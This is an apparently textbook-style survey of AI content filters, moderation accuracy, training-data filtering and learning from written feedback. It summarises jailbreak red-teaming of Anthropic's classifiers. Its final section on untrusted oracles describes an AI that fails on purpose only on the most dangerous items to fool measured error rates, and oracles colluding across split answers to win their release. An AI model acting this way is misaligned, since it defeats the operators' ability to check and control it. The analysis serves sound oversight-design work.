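A filter's answer takes effect immediately. A chatbot service blocks the reply, a social media platform removes the post, or a developer leaves the web page out of a training set. One filter may give millions or billions of these answers, nearly all about harmless or unremarkable items. Each answer must therefore take very little computation, and even a tiny error rate produces many mistakes.

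### A cheap probe before a stronger classifier

Anthropic uses filters called Constitutional Classifiers to stop its Claude models from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The name refers to a "constitution", a written list of what the filters should block and allow, which guides the creation of training examples. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a version from January 2026 with two stages:

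1. A linear probe scores every exchange while Claude is writing its reply.
2. If the score passes a threshold, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, scores the exchange too. The system combines the two scores, giving the probe a weight of 55%, and refuses if the result is too high.

A linear probe is a simple formula that uses a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant to get a total z, and turns z into a probability of harm:

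p = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

The probe uses activations that Claude computes anyway, so it adds almost no computation. In the paper's example, a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while a separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion. The probe can be this simple only because the much larger model has already processed the text.

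The probe is harder to train than to use, because each training label covers a whole exchange but the probe has to score exchanges that are still in progress. A harmful exchange may begin with several harmless sentences, and if every token counted equally in training, the probe would learn to give those sentences high harm scores. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave more weight to the points where the probe's harm score was highest. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word could not trigger a refusal. Each change reduced the share of recorded attacks that the probe missed, and using both worked best.

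The researchers compared four systems. The earlier one judged requests and replies separately, while the other three judge each reply together with its request, because some replies look harmless without the request.

| System | Computation (earlier system = 100%) | Serious breaches per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
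| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is a share of the earlier filter's computation, not of the computation used to run Claude. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its original filter added about 23% to the computation needed to run the model. If the earlier system in the table added the same share, the new one adds about 0.8%. Most of the reduction comes from the probe, which sends only 5.5% of traffic to the classifier.

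The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting in December 2025. The filter ran in the background, which lets developers see what a filter would refuse before they rely on it. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its original filter. But they measured only 0.073% for the earlier system themselves, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the new one, so the new design's clearest advantage is its lower running cost.

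To measure robustness, Anthropic had people try to get past each filter and obtain answers to eight forbidden questions. It counted a method as a serious breach if it worked on more than five of the eight, with answers at least half as detailed as those of an unprotected model. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts against the new system, the testers found one serious breach, and no method worked on all eight questions.

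One breach is too few to rank the systems with confidence. At the earlier system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 breaches on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Experts outside the test programme also found methods that worked generally against the third system in the table, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The result is good evidence that the filter makes misuse much harder, but it does not show that misuse is impossible.

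### Rare harms and false alarms

A filter that refuses only 0.05% of traffic can still be wrong in most of its refusals. Suppose that 10 million exchanges include 100 harmful ones, and that a filter flags 95% of the harmful exchanges and 0.05% of the harmless ones. It catches 95 harmful exchanges and flags about 5,000 harmless ones, so its precision is 1.9%. Now suppose that a second stage keeps 98% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones:

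| | Harmful | Harmless | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the first stage | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Still flagged after the second stage | 93 | 50 | 65% |

The calculation is simpler with odds. Each stage multiplies the odds that an exchange is harmful by the ratio of its TPR to its FPR:

odds after both stages = odds before × (TPR₁ / FPR₁) × (TPR₂ / FPR₂)

Here the odds start at 1 to 99,999. The first stage multiplies them by 1,900 and the second by 98, which brings them to about 1.9 to 1, a probability of about 65%.

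The second stage's rates have to hold for the exchanges that the first stage flags. Developers often measure such rates on ordinary traffic, and using those figures here assumes that the two stages make mistakes independently. In practice, the second stage is often more likely to flag a harmless exchange if the first stage has flagged it too. Both stages may flag a nursing student's question about nerve agents, for example, because both respond to the same words. If the second stage kept 20% of the false flags instead of 1%, a thousand harmless exchanges would remain and precision would be only 8.5%.

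A harmful exchange that the first stage passes never reaches the second. In this example, the whole system therefore cannot catch more than 95% of harmful exchanges, however good the second stage is. Developers make the first stage oversensitive to reduce these misses. Anthropic's probe escalates 110 times as many exchanges as the system finally refuses.

Some evidence suggests that a probe and a separate classifier make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues had several classifiers score about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. The probe's ranking differed more from the Haiku classifier's than two fine-tuned classifiers' rankings differed from each other. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier also let fewer attacks through than combining the two fine-tuned classifiers, which cost more to run. However, these results concern attacks, and precision depends on whether the classifiers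 make independent mistakes on harmless exchanges. The researchers also found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so its false alarms are probably concentrated among scientists and students.

How much precision matters depends on what happens after a flag. In the example, using the first stage alone would cause one mistaken refusal per 2,000 harmless exchanges. Most users would rarely notice, though a toxicologist might be refused every day. If the company instead banned every user whose exchange the first stage flagged, about 98% of the bans would be mistakes.

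### Hate speech at its real frequency

Researchers often test content filters on collections in which a third or more of the items are harmful, which makes precision look much better than it would be in use. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, measured performance at the real base rate. They took a random sample of 30,000 tweets in each of eight languages, all from one day in September 2022, and three people labelled each tweet. On average, 0.29% were hateful.

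The researchers gave GPT-5.1 a written definition of hate speech and told it to answer only 1 or 0 for each tweet. It caught a large share of the hateful tweets, but its precision was very low. They also tested programs that give each tweet a score, including Perspective API, a widely used commercial service. No threshold on these scores gave both high precision and a high true positive rate.

Perspective outperformed the other scoring programs in every language, but its quality varied greatly between languages. The table gives its average precision, meaning its precision averaged over thresholds that catch increasing shares of the hateful tweets. A random ordering would score about the base rate, the proportion of tweets that are hateful, which is below 0.01 in all eight languages.

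| Language | Hateful tweets in 30,000 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| French | 181 | 0.31 |
| Spanish | 97 | 0.28 |
| Portuguese | 32 | 0.21 |
| German | 74 | 0.12 |
| English | 58 | 0.11 |
| Arabic | 76 | 0.08 |
| Indonesian | 37 | 0.08 |
| Turkish | 151 | 0.02 |

Differences in base rates do not explain this pattern. Hateful tweets were nearly five times as common in Turkish as in Portuguese, which should have made high precision easier to achieve, yet the Turkish score was a tenth of the Portuguese one. The Portuguese score is imprecise because it is based on only 32 hateful tweets, but not imprecise enough to account for the difference.

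The most common false alarms were offensive tweets that did not attack a protected group. They made up 38% of the tweets in the top 0.5% of scores. Other false alarms quoted hateful language to report or criticise it.

The scores were a poor basis for removing tweets automatically, but they ranked tweets quite well. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. Among 10,000 typical tweets, 29 are hateful, and a reviewer who read the 320 with the highest scores would find 14 or 15 of them. That reviewer would find one hateful tweet in every 22, compared with one in 345 for tweets chosen at random. GPT-5.1's answers of 1 or 0 don't show reviewers which of the flagged tweets to read first. A score is therefore more useful than a yes or no when people make the final decision.

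Tonneau and colleagues simulated such a system. A program ranked tweets by their score and by how many people had responded to them in the first ten minutes, and three people reviewed each of the top tweets. With the number of moderators Twitter reported for six of the languages, this would have prevented 24.5% of users' engagement with hateful tweets. Preventing 80% in all eight languages would have taken about 21,700 moderators and cost 7.9% of Twitter's annual revenue. Reviewing only the top tweets could achieve this because 11% of the hateful tweets received 80% of the early engagement. The simulation assumes that reviewers recognise every hateful tweet they see, which is optimistic because the study's own annotators agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.50).

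### Models that apply a written policy

Chance and Chang (2026) report in *Policy Over Purpose* that Perspective is closing and that platforms are turning to language models that receive the moderation policy in their prompt. A platform can then change its rules by editing a document instead of retraining a classifier. But a policy that human moderators can follow may leave too many cases open for a model.

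In *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, Badhe and Tiwari (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, a policy with three categories: hate speech, merely offensive, and normal. The model put 60.2% of 500 posts in the right category. Of the 137 posts that mentioned a protected group but were not hate speech, it labelled 40.9% as hate speech. Two other models did worse, at 48.9% and 54.7%. Some of the posts mislabelled as hate speech were insulting.

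Gemini's error rate varied widely across groups. It mislabelled 4 of 29 posts that mentioned women and 9 of 11 that mentioned Jewish people. The second sample is tiny, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

The researchers then added rules to the prompt without changing the policy or the model. A stronger model, Gemini 4 Argon, studied the smaller model's mistakes on 480 labelled posts and wrote ten rules. The smaller model had to check the exceptions in each part of the policy before the violations, and each rule included the conditions under which it did not apply. The share of wrong hate-speech labels on posts about protected groups fell from 40.9% to 16.8%, and overall accuracy rose to 68.6%. The rules corrected 79 labels but introduced 37 new errors, and the smaller model still mislabelled 7 of the 11 posts about Jewish people.

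The same method also improved results on a task outside moderation. Given only a summary of the EU's rules on unfair contract terms, the model wrongly marked 51% of lawful liability and scope-of-service clauses as unfair. Adding eleven rules raised its overall accuracy from 75.1% to 85.7%. In both experiments the model still answered with one of three labels, so the improvement came entirely from a better question, which a stronger model wrote using human labels.

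Such rules can also shift errors from one kind to another. On a second collection of posts, Gemini given only the policy mostly missed bias that a post only implied, so the new rules were written to catch more of it. Accuracy rose from 73.1% to 80.0%, but wrong hate-speech labels on posts about protected groups rose from 2 of 27 to 5 of 27.

Precision would be far lower on a live platform because hate speech made up 31% of the posts in the first collection, about a hundred times its share in Tonneau and colleagues' sample.

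Two filters with similar overall scores can fail in opposite ways. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of each dialect labelled the comments in that dialect as sexist or not. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra flagged too many comments as sexist, including religious advice about modest dress and neutral debate about gender roles. Giving it the annotators' definition of sexism reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. Smaller models fine-tuned on the comments missed sexism that was implicit or took the form of advice about how women should behave. A platform that compared only overall scores would miss this difference, though the first kind of error can silence religious users and the second can leave women exposed to subtle abuse. Performance was also lower on Egyptian Arabic,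 which the researchers could only partly explain.

Models of every kind made more errors on comments about which the annotators disagreed, and some of those counted errors are reasonable judgments.

The meaning of a slur can depend on who uses it, but a filter usually lacks that information. Chance and Chang tested eight systems, mostly from 2024, on 300 posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted communities have reclaimed as terms of pride or friendship. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post. No system reliably matched their labels, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. Some of the specialised filters could only classify posts as harmful or not, and the researchers counted "harmful" as "derogatory",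 so part of the disagreement may come from the difference between those two categories.

Dialect alone can also affect a score. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) cites an audit in which several language models rated the same sentences as more toxic in African American English than in standard American English. A single error rate for a whole platform would hide all of these differences, so developers need to measure errors separately for each language, dialect and group.

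### What platforms report about their own filters

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish figures on their moderation, including the accuracy of automated systems. The first reports in a common format came out in early 2026, as the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) explains. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the reports of eight platforms for the second half of 2025. The reports use the term recall for the true positive rate:

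| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Accuracy is nearly useless for judging these filters because most content breaks no rules. If YouTube's three figures describe the same set of content, about 1.1% of it broke the rules, and the filter caught only one violation in 670 despite its accuracy of 98.9%. Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100% although its filter missed nearly half of the violations.

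Recall is hard to measure because a platform has to know how many violations its filter missed. The usual method is to have people label a random sample of everything users post, but the sample must be huge when violations are rare. Some platforms may be reporting a figure that is easier to measure. Social Media Today reported that TikTok's automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review, the same figure TikTok gave as its recall. TikTok's figure therefore appears to be the share of known violations that software handled alone, which would leave out violations that nobody found.

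High precision still leaves many mistakes at this scale. According to *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (Drecksler, 2026), the company reported about 104 million removals for the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them by automated systems without human review. If the earlier precision of 97.6% still held, about 2.3 million of those automated removals were wrong. TikTok (2025) had reported an accuracy of 99.2% on 27.8 million removals in the first half of 2025, but that figure may use a different definition.

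Appeals offer a check that doesn't depend on a platform's own definition of accuracy. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own procedures, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. In the first half of 2025, independent settlement bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

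These rates probably overstate how often moderation is wrong, because people mostly appeal decisions they think are mistaken. Many users never appeal, so the number of reversals understates the number of mistakes. The Commission's figures combine automated and human decisions, so they cannot be used to tell whether filters make more mistakes than people do.

### Choosing which pages a model learns from

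Developers of language models collect most of their training text from the web, much of which is advertising, spam or lists of links. Having a strong model read trillions of words to find the good pages would cost too much, so developers have it teach a cheaper one:

1. A strong language model grades a sample of pages for quality.
2. A small classifier learns to predict those grades from the text.
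3. The classifier scores every page, and a program keeps those above a threshold.

The best-known example is FineWeb-Edu, which Hugging Face released in 2024. Llama 3 70B, a Meta model, graded about 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. A small classifier then scored a collection of 15 trillion tokens. The developers kept only pages that scored at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion tokens. To measure the benefit, they trained the same small model on equal amounts of filtered and unfiltered text. Filtering raised the model's score from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a test of school science.

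DCLM, another project from 2024, used a simpler classifier that was not trained on grades from a strong model. It learned to tell examples of good answers and explanations from ordinary web pages, and the researchers kept the tenth of pages it scored highest. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on those pages scored 64% on MMLU, 6.6 points more than the best earlier model with public training data, and needed 40% less computation. The filter was one of several differences between the two models.

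These effects are large, but they come from billions of "keep" or "discard" decisions. The gains also depend on the test used. A filter that favours educational pages should help most on exams, and it may remove fiction, conversation or practical advice that is useful for other purposes.

Developers can look for wrongly discarded pages in three ways. The simplest is to compare the small classifier's outputs with the strong model's grades on pages the classifier has not seen. FineWeb-Edu's classifier reached an F1 score of 82% on this test (F1 combines precision and TPR, and 100% means perfect agreement). This method finds the small classifier's mistakes but not the strong model's, because it treats the strong model's grades as correct.

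A second way is to train models on differently filtered text. This measures the overall effect, which is what developers care about most, though it cannot identify individual mistakes. Nemotron-CC, a dataset Nvidia released in December 2024, suggests that the strict filters had discarded a lot of useful text. Nvidia combined several classifiers, relied less on fixed rules and had a model rephrase some pages. The full dataset had four times as much distinct human-written text as DCLM, and models trained on it matched DCLM's on MMLU. The extra text matters in long training runs, which would otherwise repeat the same pages.

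The third way is to examine who wrote the discarded pages. A 2021 audit of C4, an older web collection, examined a filter that removed any page containing a word from a blocklist. The filter removed about 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6% in white-aligned English. A word list is cruder than a trained classifier, but a classifier can also learn to treat a dialect as a sign of low quality, and average test scores would not reveal it.

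### Removing hazardous knowledge

Developers can also filter training data to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by removing text related to biological threats before training. Its filter was another cascade, in which a list of technical terms flagged suspicious documents and a classifier then judged most of them. The resulting models kept their general knowledge but did no better than chance at completing statements about the removed subject. On multiple-choice questions, filtering worked less well than circuit-breaking, a method that changes a trained model so that harmful requests disrupt its internal processing.

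Filtering's main advantage is that it is hard to undo. If a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can remove its refusals with a little extra training, but they cannot easily add knowledge that the model never acquired. The models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. They could still use dangerous information that a user put into the prompt, so filtering doesn't protect a model that can search the web.

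Later work supports the claim about durability, at least for language models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites two studies from 2026 in which undoing a data filter took orders of magnitude more computation than undoing other safeguards. The evidence is less clear for models trained on biological sequences instead of text. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left certain viral genomes out of its training data, and other researchers recovered some of the missing abilities by training it on those genomes. How much protection remained is hard to tell, because nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without the filter.

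Low precision matters less in a filter for training data than in one for a chatbot. Suppose a billion pages include 10,000 hazardous ones, and a filter catches 95% of the hazardous pages and wrongly discards 1% of the harmless ones. It removes 9,500 hazardous pages and about 10 million harmless ones, so its precision is only 0.1%. Yet the model loses just 1% of its training text, and no user receives a mistaken refusal.

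The loss is more serious if it falls mainly on one subject. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) points out that hazardous and legitimate biology share vocabulary, concepts and causal explanations, so a filter cannot separate them cleanly. In the example above, the 10 million harmless pages could include most of the web's material on virology. General test scores would hardly change, so developers have to test the filtered model on neighbouring subjects to detect the damage.

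*Mark, Don't Erase* proposes labelling dangerous sentences in training data instead of deleting them. A special marker precedes each one, and the model learns to refuse questions whose answers belong under that marker. According to the paper, models refuse more precisely when they know more about the hazardous subject, because they can better tell a dangerous question from a harmless one. A person or classifier still has to decide which sentences to mark, but a harmless sentence marked by mistake stays in the training text. However, the model keeps the dangerous knowledge, so the method lacks the durability that makes filtering attractive for models with public weights.

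## Scores compared with written feedback

When a program fails a test, the testing software usually records which input caused the failure and what the output should have been. Pass/fail training discards that record and keeps only a zero. Similarly, a language model acting as a judge may write several paragraphs about an answer, but the developer uses only the grade.

Written feedback can give a learner facts that it had no way to work out, such as the expected output of a hidden test. It can also save the learner work by pointing out something it could have found in the problem itself, such as a faulty step in a proof. A learner that gets only a score misses facts it can't recover in the first case. In the second case, it could in principle find the same thing by using more computation.

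### Training on error messages

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, describe a method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which one model is both student and teacher:

1. The model makes several attempts at a problem, usually eight.
2. A program runs each attempt and returns a mark, plus an error message if the attempt failed.
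3. The same model receives the problem again with feedback added. The feedback is a successful attempt from the same group if there is one, and otherwise the error message.
4. The model writes nothing new. It goes through its original attempt and computes how probable each possible next token is, now that the feedback is in view.
5. Training moves the model's predictions without the feedback toward its predictions with it.

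Each possible token therefore gets its own advantage:

advantage = ln (probability with feedback / probability without feedback)

Suppose a token causes a bug, and the error message lowers its probability from 0.9 to 0.3. Its advantage is −1.10. If the correct token's probability rises from 0.05 to 0.6, its advantage is +2.48. Tokens that the feedback does not affect get an advantage of about zero. GRPO would give every token in the failed attempt the same negative advantage.

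Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 131 recent programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. Before this training, the model solved 27.9%. GRPO raised this to 41.2% and SDPO to 48.8%. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter of the attempts. Both methods used similar computation per attempt, because rereading an attempt takes much less computation than writing one.

Training and the final evaluation appear to have used the same 131 problems, and the tests used in training were a random half of the final ones. The scores therefore measure how well the model learned these problems, which is easier than solving new ones. Unlike a fail mark, some error messages included a test's expected output and so revealed part of the final evaluation.

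SDPO's lead over GRPO grew with model size. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small older model, SDPO did worse than GRPO, probably because the model could not use the feedback well.

### How much the text contributed

SDPO also beat GRPO on science questions and tool use, where there were no error messages and the only feedback was the model's own successful attempts, as identified by the marks. After five hours of training on the same hardware, average accuracy was 70.2% with SDPO and 66.6% with GRPO, although GRPO did better in three of the ten combinations of model and subject. Both methods used the same kind of marks, and the improvement came from comparing failed attempts with successful ones token by token. Part of the apparent weakness of pass/fail marks therefore comes from the algorithm that uses them.

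Hübotter and colleagues then varied the feedback on the programming problems while keeping the model and method the same:

| What the teacher saw | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Error messages only | 39.9% |
| The model's own successful attempts only | 42.6% |
| Both kinds | 48.3% |
| Both kinds, plus the attempt under review | 44.5% |

Error messages alone did no better than GRPO did with marks, though GRPO's 41.2% came from a slightly longer run. Successful attempts and error messages together produced a gain of 20.4 points. Successful attempts alone, which need only pass/fail marks, produced 14.7 points, or 72% of that gain, and adding the messages produced the other 5.7. The teacher normally received a message only when no attempt in the group had passed, so the messages' contribution probably came from problems the model had not yet solved, which give GRPO no training signal.

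Another variant averaged SDPO's advantages over each attempt, leaving one number per attempt, as in GRPO. This variant beat GRPO but did worse than full SDPO, so both the content of the feedback and the token-by-token detail helped.

### Hard problems with only a pass or fail

SDPO can also train a model on a single problem until it finds a solution. Hübotter and colleagues tried this on 19 programming problems that Qwen3-8B rarely solved, nine of which they classed as very hard. They compared it with repeated independent attempts and with a conversation in which the model kept earlier error messages in its prompt. The table shows how often each method found a solution within 2,750 attempts:

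| Method | Nine very hard problems | All 19 problems |
|---|---|---|
| SDPO | 53.2% | 78% |
| Independent attempts | 41.5% | 72.3% |
| Error messages kept in the prompt | 35.6% | 68.4% |

On the very hard problems, SDPO needed about a third as many attempts as either alternative to reach a 22% chance of success. This is the comparison most favourable to SDPO. If unsuccessful runs are counted as 2,750 attempts, SDPO averaged 1,739 attempts and independent sampling 2,180, a saving of only a fifth. SDPO was more than ten times as fast on two of the 19 problems and clearly slower on seven. These counts also exclude the computation SDPO uses to update the model.

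Receiving error messages was not enough to improve results on these problems. The conversation method also received them, but did slightly worse than independent attempts that ignored them. One likely reason is that its prompt filled up after roughly a thousand attempts, which pushed out the oldest messages.

### Critiques from a stronger model

Most written feedback comes from people or language models, though error messages come from programs. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters critique the work of Llama-3.1-8B. The critic saw the problem and Llama's attempt, but no reference answer, and wrote up to 200 words. Llama then read the critique and tried again. The aim was to improve Llama's first attempts, because users would not supply critiques.

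The researchers tried two ways of doing this. Self-distillation trains the model to give its revised answer from the original question alone. Feedback modelling adds to ordinary reinforcement learning by also training the model to predict the critique.

Self-distillation needs a suitable baseline to subtract from the rewards. Suppose two of eight first attempts are right, and all eight are right after the critique. Subtracting the average reward of the second attempts gives every revised answer an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from its improvement. Song and colleagues therefore subtract the average reward of the first attempts, which gives each revised answer an advantage of +0.75.

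They compared both methods with GRPO in two forms. One trained on single attempts and marks. The other included the critique and the second attempt, and rewarded both attempts. The table shows accuracy on the first attempt, without any critique:

| Test | Untrained | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, with critique | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
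| Shortest Path (grid puzzles) | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Binary Matrix (grid puzzles) | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| MATH-500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |

The gains were very large on two of the puzzles and small on the mathematics tests. In Shortest Path, the model has to find a route through a grid or report that none exists. With marks alone, it got stuck answering "infeasible" to every grid. A critique could identify a particular move as allowed, which gave the model a way to correct that answer.

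The most direct comparison of correctness verdicts with written critiques replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the model's answer was correct, and kept the method, the learner and the second attempt the same. Self-distillation worked clearly better with full critiques on both Knights and Knaves and MATH-500. With GRPO, however, first-attempt accuracy on Knights and Knaves was about the same with either kind of feedback, because GRPO barely used the critiques to improve first attempts.

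These critiques contained no outside facts, since a logic puzzle states everything needed to solve it and the critic had no answer key. They gave the learner the results of reasoning by a model about 30 times its size, most of which would have been lost in a bare verdict from the same critic. The experiment therefore shows how useful a stronger model's explanations are to a weaker one, but not how much of the benefit depends on the critic being stronger. It also doesn't compare this learner with one that simply imitates the larger model's solutions.

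### Rewriting the instructions

Feedback can also improve a system without changing its weights. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a method that rewrites the prompts of a system built from language models:

1. The system tries three training tasks, and an evaluation program returns a score and a comment on each.
2. A language model reads the prompt, the attempts and the comments, and writes a new prompt.
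3. If the new prompt scores better on the same three tasks, GEPA tests it on a validation set and adds it to a pool.
4. GEPA picks the next prompt to revise from those that score best on at least one validation task.

Qwen3-8B's average accuracy over six tasks rose from 45.2% to 48.9% with GRPO and to 54.9% with GEPA. GRPO used 24,000 attempts per task, while GEPA used about 3,900. GRPO did better on AIME 2025, at 38% against 32%, though that test has only 30 problems.

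This comparison changes several things at once, because GRPO adjusts weights and GEPA edits prompts. MIPROv2 is a closer comparison. It also optimises prompts, but it chooses among candidate instructions and worked examples by their scores. Agrawal and colleagues gave it about as many attempts as GEPA got, and it averaged 47.8%.

Even so, written comments do not explain all of GEPA's lead. On the four tasks outside mathematics, MIPROv2 averaged 55.1%, a version of GEPA that always revised the best prompt so far averaged 54.9%, and the full GEPA averaged 61.3%. The comments thus gave no advantage over scores until GEPA also kept a varied pool of prompts, which it selects by score. With another model, GPT-4.1 Mini, two older methods that received similar comments gained 3.3 and 6.1 points over six tasks, while MIPROv2 gained 5.6 and GEPA gained 12.2.

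What the comments contained also varied by task. The next table compares GEPA on GPT-4.1 Mini with a version of MIPROv2 that, like GEPA, changes only the instructions:

| Task | Content of the comment | Start | MIPROv2, instructions only | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several documents) | Documents still to find | 38.0% | 38.0% | 69.0% |
| HoVer (checking claims) | Documents found and still to find | 46.3% | 51.3% | 51.7% |
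| IFBench (precise instructions) | Requirements met and missed | 47.8% | 52.0% | 52.7% |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | Separate scores for quality and privacy | 78.6% | 91.9% | 94.5% |

GEPA's written comments for HotpotQA and HoVer drew on the answer key, so they added information the system could not have been sure of. GEPA had a very large advantage on HotpotQA but almost none on HoVer. On IFBench and PUPA, an optimiser that saw only overall scores came within three points of GEPA.

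### Repairing answers instead of ranking them

Best-of-N selection uses a verifier's comments only to rank the candidates. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (Tomihari and Ichikawa, 2026) also uses them to write new candidates. One model performs every step. It checks each candidate against a list of criteria, marking each criterion as satisfied, violated or unknown, and picks a winner. If all the scores are low or too many marks are "unknown", it writes three more candidates: a repair of the winner, a repair of the runner-up, and a solution that takes a new approach. It then chooses between the original winner and any new candidates that pass basic checks, which for programs include the public tests.

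The researchers compared repair with a verifier that only ranked the same initial candidates, using two models on eight benchmarks. Repair did better in nine of the 16 cases, equally well in four and worse in three. Most of the differences were small. The largest was 4.0 points on GPQA Diamond, or eight questions.

On LiveCodeBench, all five initial programs from Google's Gemma 4 31B were wrong on 117 of the 1,055 problems, and repair solved 18 of these. With Qwen3-32B, repair solved 7 of 215 such problems. But Gemma also submitted wrong programs for 18 problems where at least one initial program had been correct. Its final score was therefore 88.9%, the same as if it had always chosen a correct initial program when there was one, and 1.3 points higher than with ranking alone.

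Tomihari and Ichikawa did not test how well three extra attempts would do without comments. Some of those attempts would also have solved new problems, and the public tests would have removed many of the failures. It is therefore unknown how many of the 18 rescues depended on the verifier's comments.

### Between a mark and a paragraph

Some formats, such as marks on individual steps, give more detail than a single mark while still limiting the answer to fixed options. In the household tasks described earlier, scoring each action as well as the outcome added about ten points without any written explanation.

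GEPA's comments on two tasks amounted to itemised marks, with a checklist for IFBench and two scores for PUPA. MIPROv2 used only the overall score and achieved 86% of GEPA's gain on IFBench and 84% on PUPA, so the extra detail can account for only a small part of the improvement on those tasks. GEPA's model also read the full attempts, which may have been enough to work out why a score was low without the comments.

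Identifying one line of a 100-line program takes at most 6.6 bits, whereas a 200-word critique can carry hundreds. SDPO's error messages often included a line number, but Hübotter and colleagues did not test the line number alone. The rest of the message might also matter. In their example of a division by zero, the message included both the line and the input that caused the crash, and a programmer can use that input to reproduce the fault.

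## When the answering system is not trusted

A generator can learn more from a written critique than from a score or a yes/no answer, but a critique also gives its writer more opportunity to mislead. Designers of low-bandwidth oracles give up the critique to remove that opportunity. In the practices described so far, judges and filters made mistakes because items were hard, questions were badly worded, or a policy had learned to exploit the judge or filter. A powerful oracle with aims of its own could choose when to be wrong, so its average error rate would reveal little about the harm its errors cause.

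In the earlier example, 10,000 of a billion web pages are hazardous. Suppose one filter misses 100 hazardous pages at random, while another deliberately passes the 100 most dangerous. Both have a true positive rate of 99%, and a test on 1,000 randomly chosen hazardous pages would show about ten misses for each. Only someone who read and understood the missed pages could tell the filters apart. Correcting for measured error rates does not help either, since a system that could recognise the labelled sample could answer all of it correctly and make errors only afterwards.

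### What makes a short answer safe

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent and, instead of relying on measured accuracy, ask when it would have no reason to give a harmful answer. A list of harmless answers is not enough, because the answers can combine into something dangerous.

Their main condition is that the reward is episodic, meaning that the oracle optimizes only for the reward on its next answer and not for the state of the world many questions later. An oracle that optimized for longer-term outcomes might give a series of answers that are each safe on their own but together lead to its release.

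Using a fresh oracle for each question does not remove the problem. For the question with 1,024 possible answers and a safety limit of 5 bits, one oracle could supply the first 5 bits and another the last 5. Each chooses from 32 messages that the designers have judged safe, but the two halves can form 1,024 messages that nobody has judged. If the operators cannot tell whether the first half is right until they have the second, both rewards depend on the combined message. Each oracle could then supply half of a dangerous message, expecting the other to do the same, because release would bring both oracles a higher reward than honest answers would.

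The operators can avoid this by settling each answer before asking the next question. They check the first half, reward the first oracle and shut it down, and only then start the second. The first oracle then gains nothing from what the second does.

Only some questions can be divided this way. If a fault lies in a chain of 1,024 processing steps, an oracle can identify one of 32 blocks, engineers can test that block, and a second oracle can identify one of the 32 steps inside it. But if the question is which of 1,024 chemicals would make the best drug, the first 5 bits only narrow the list to 32 chemicals. A laboratory could not confirm that the best one is among them without testing many chemicals, which is the work the oracle was supposed to save.

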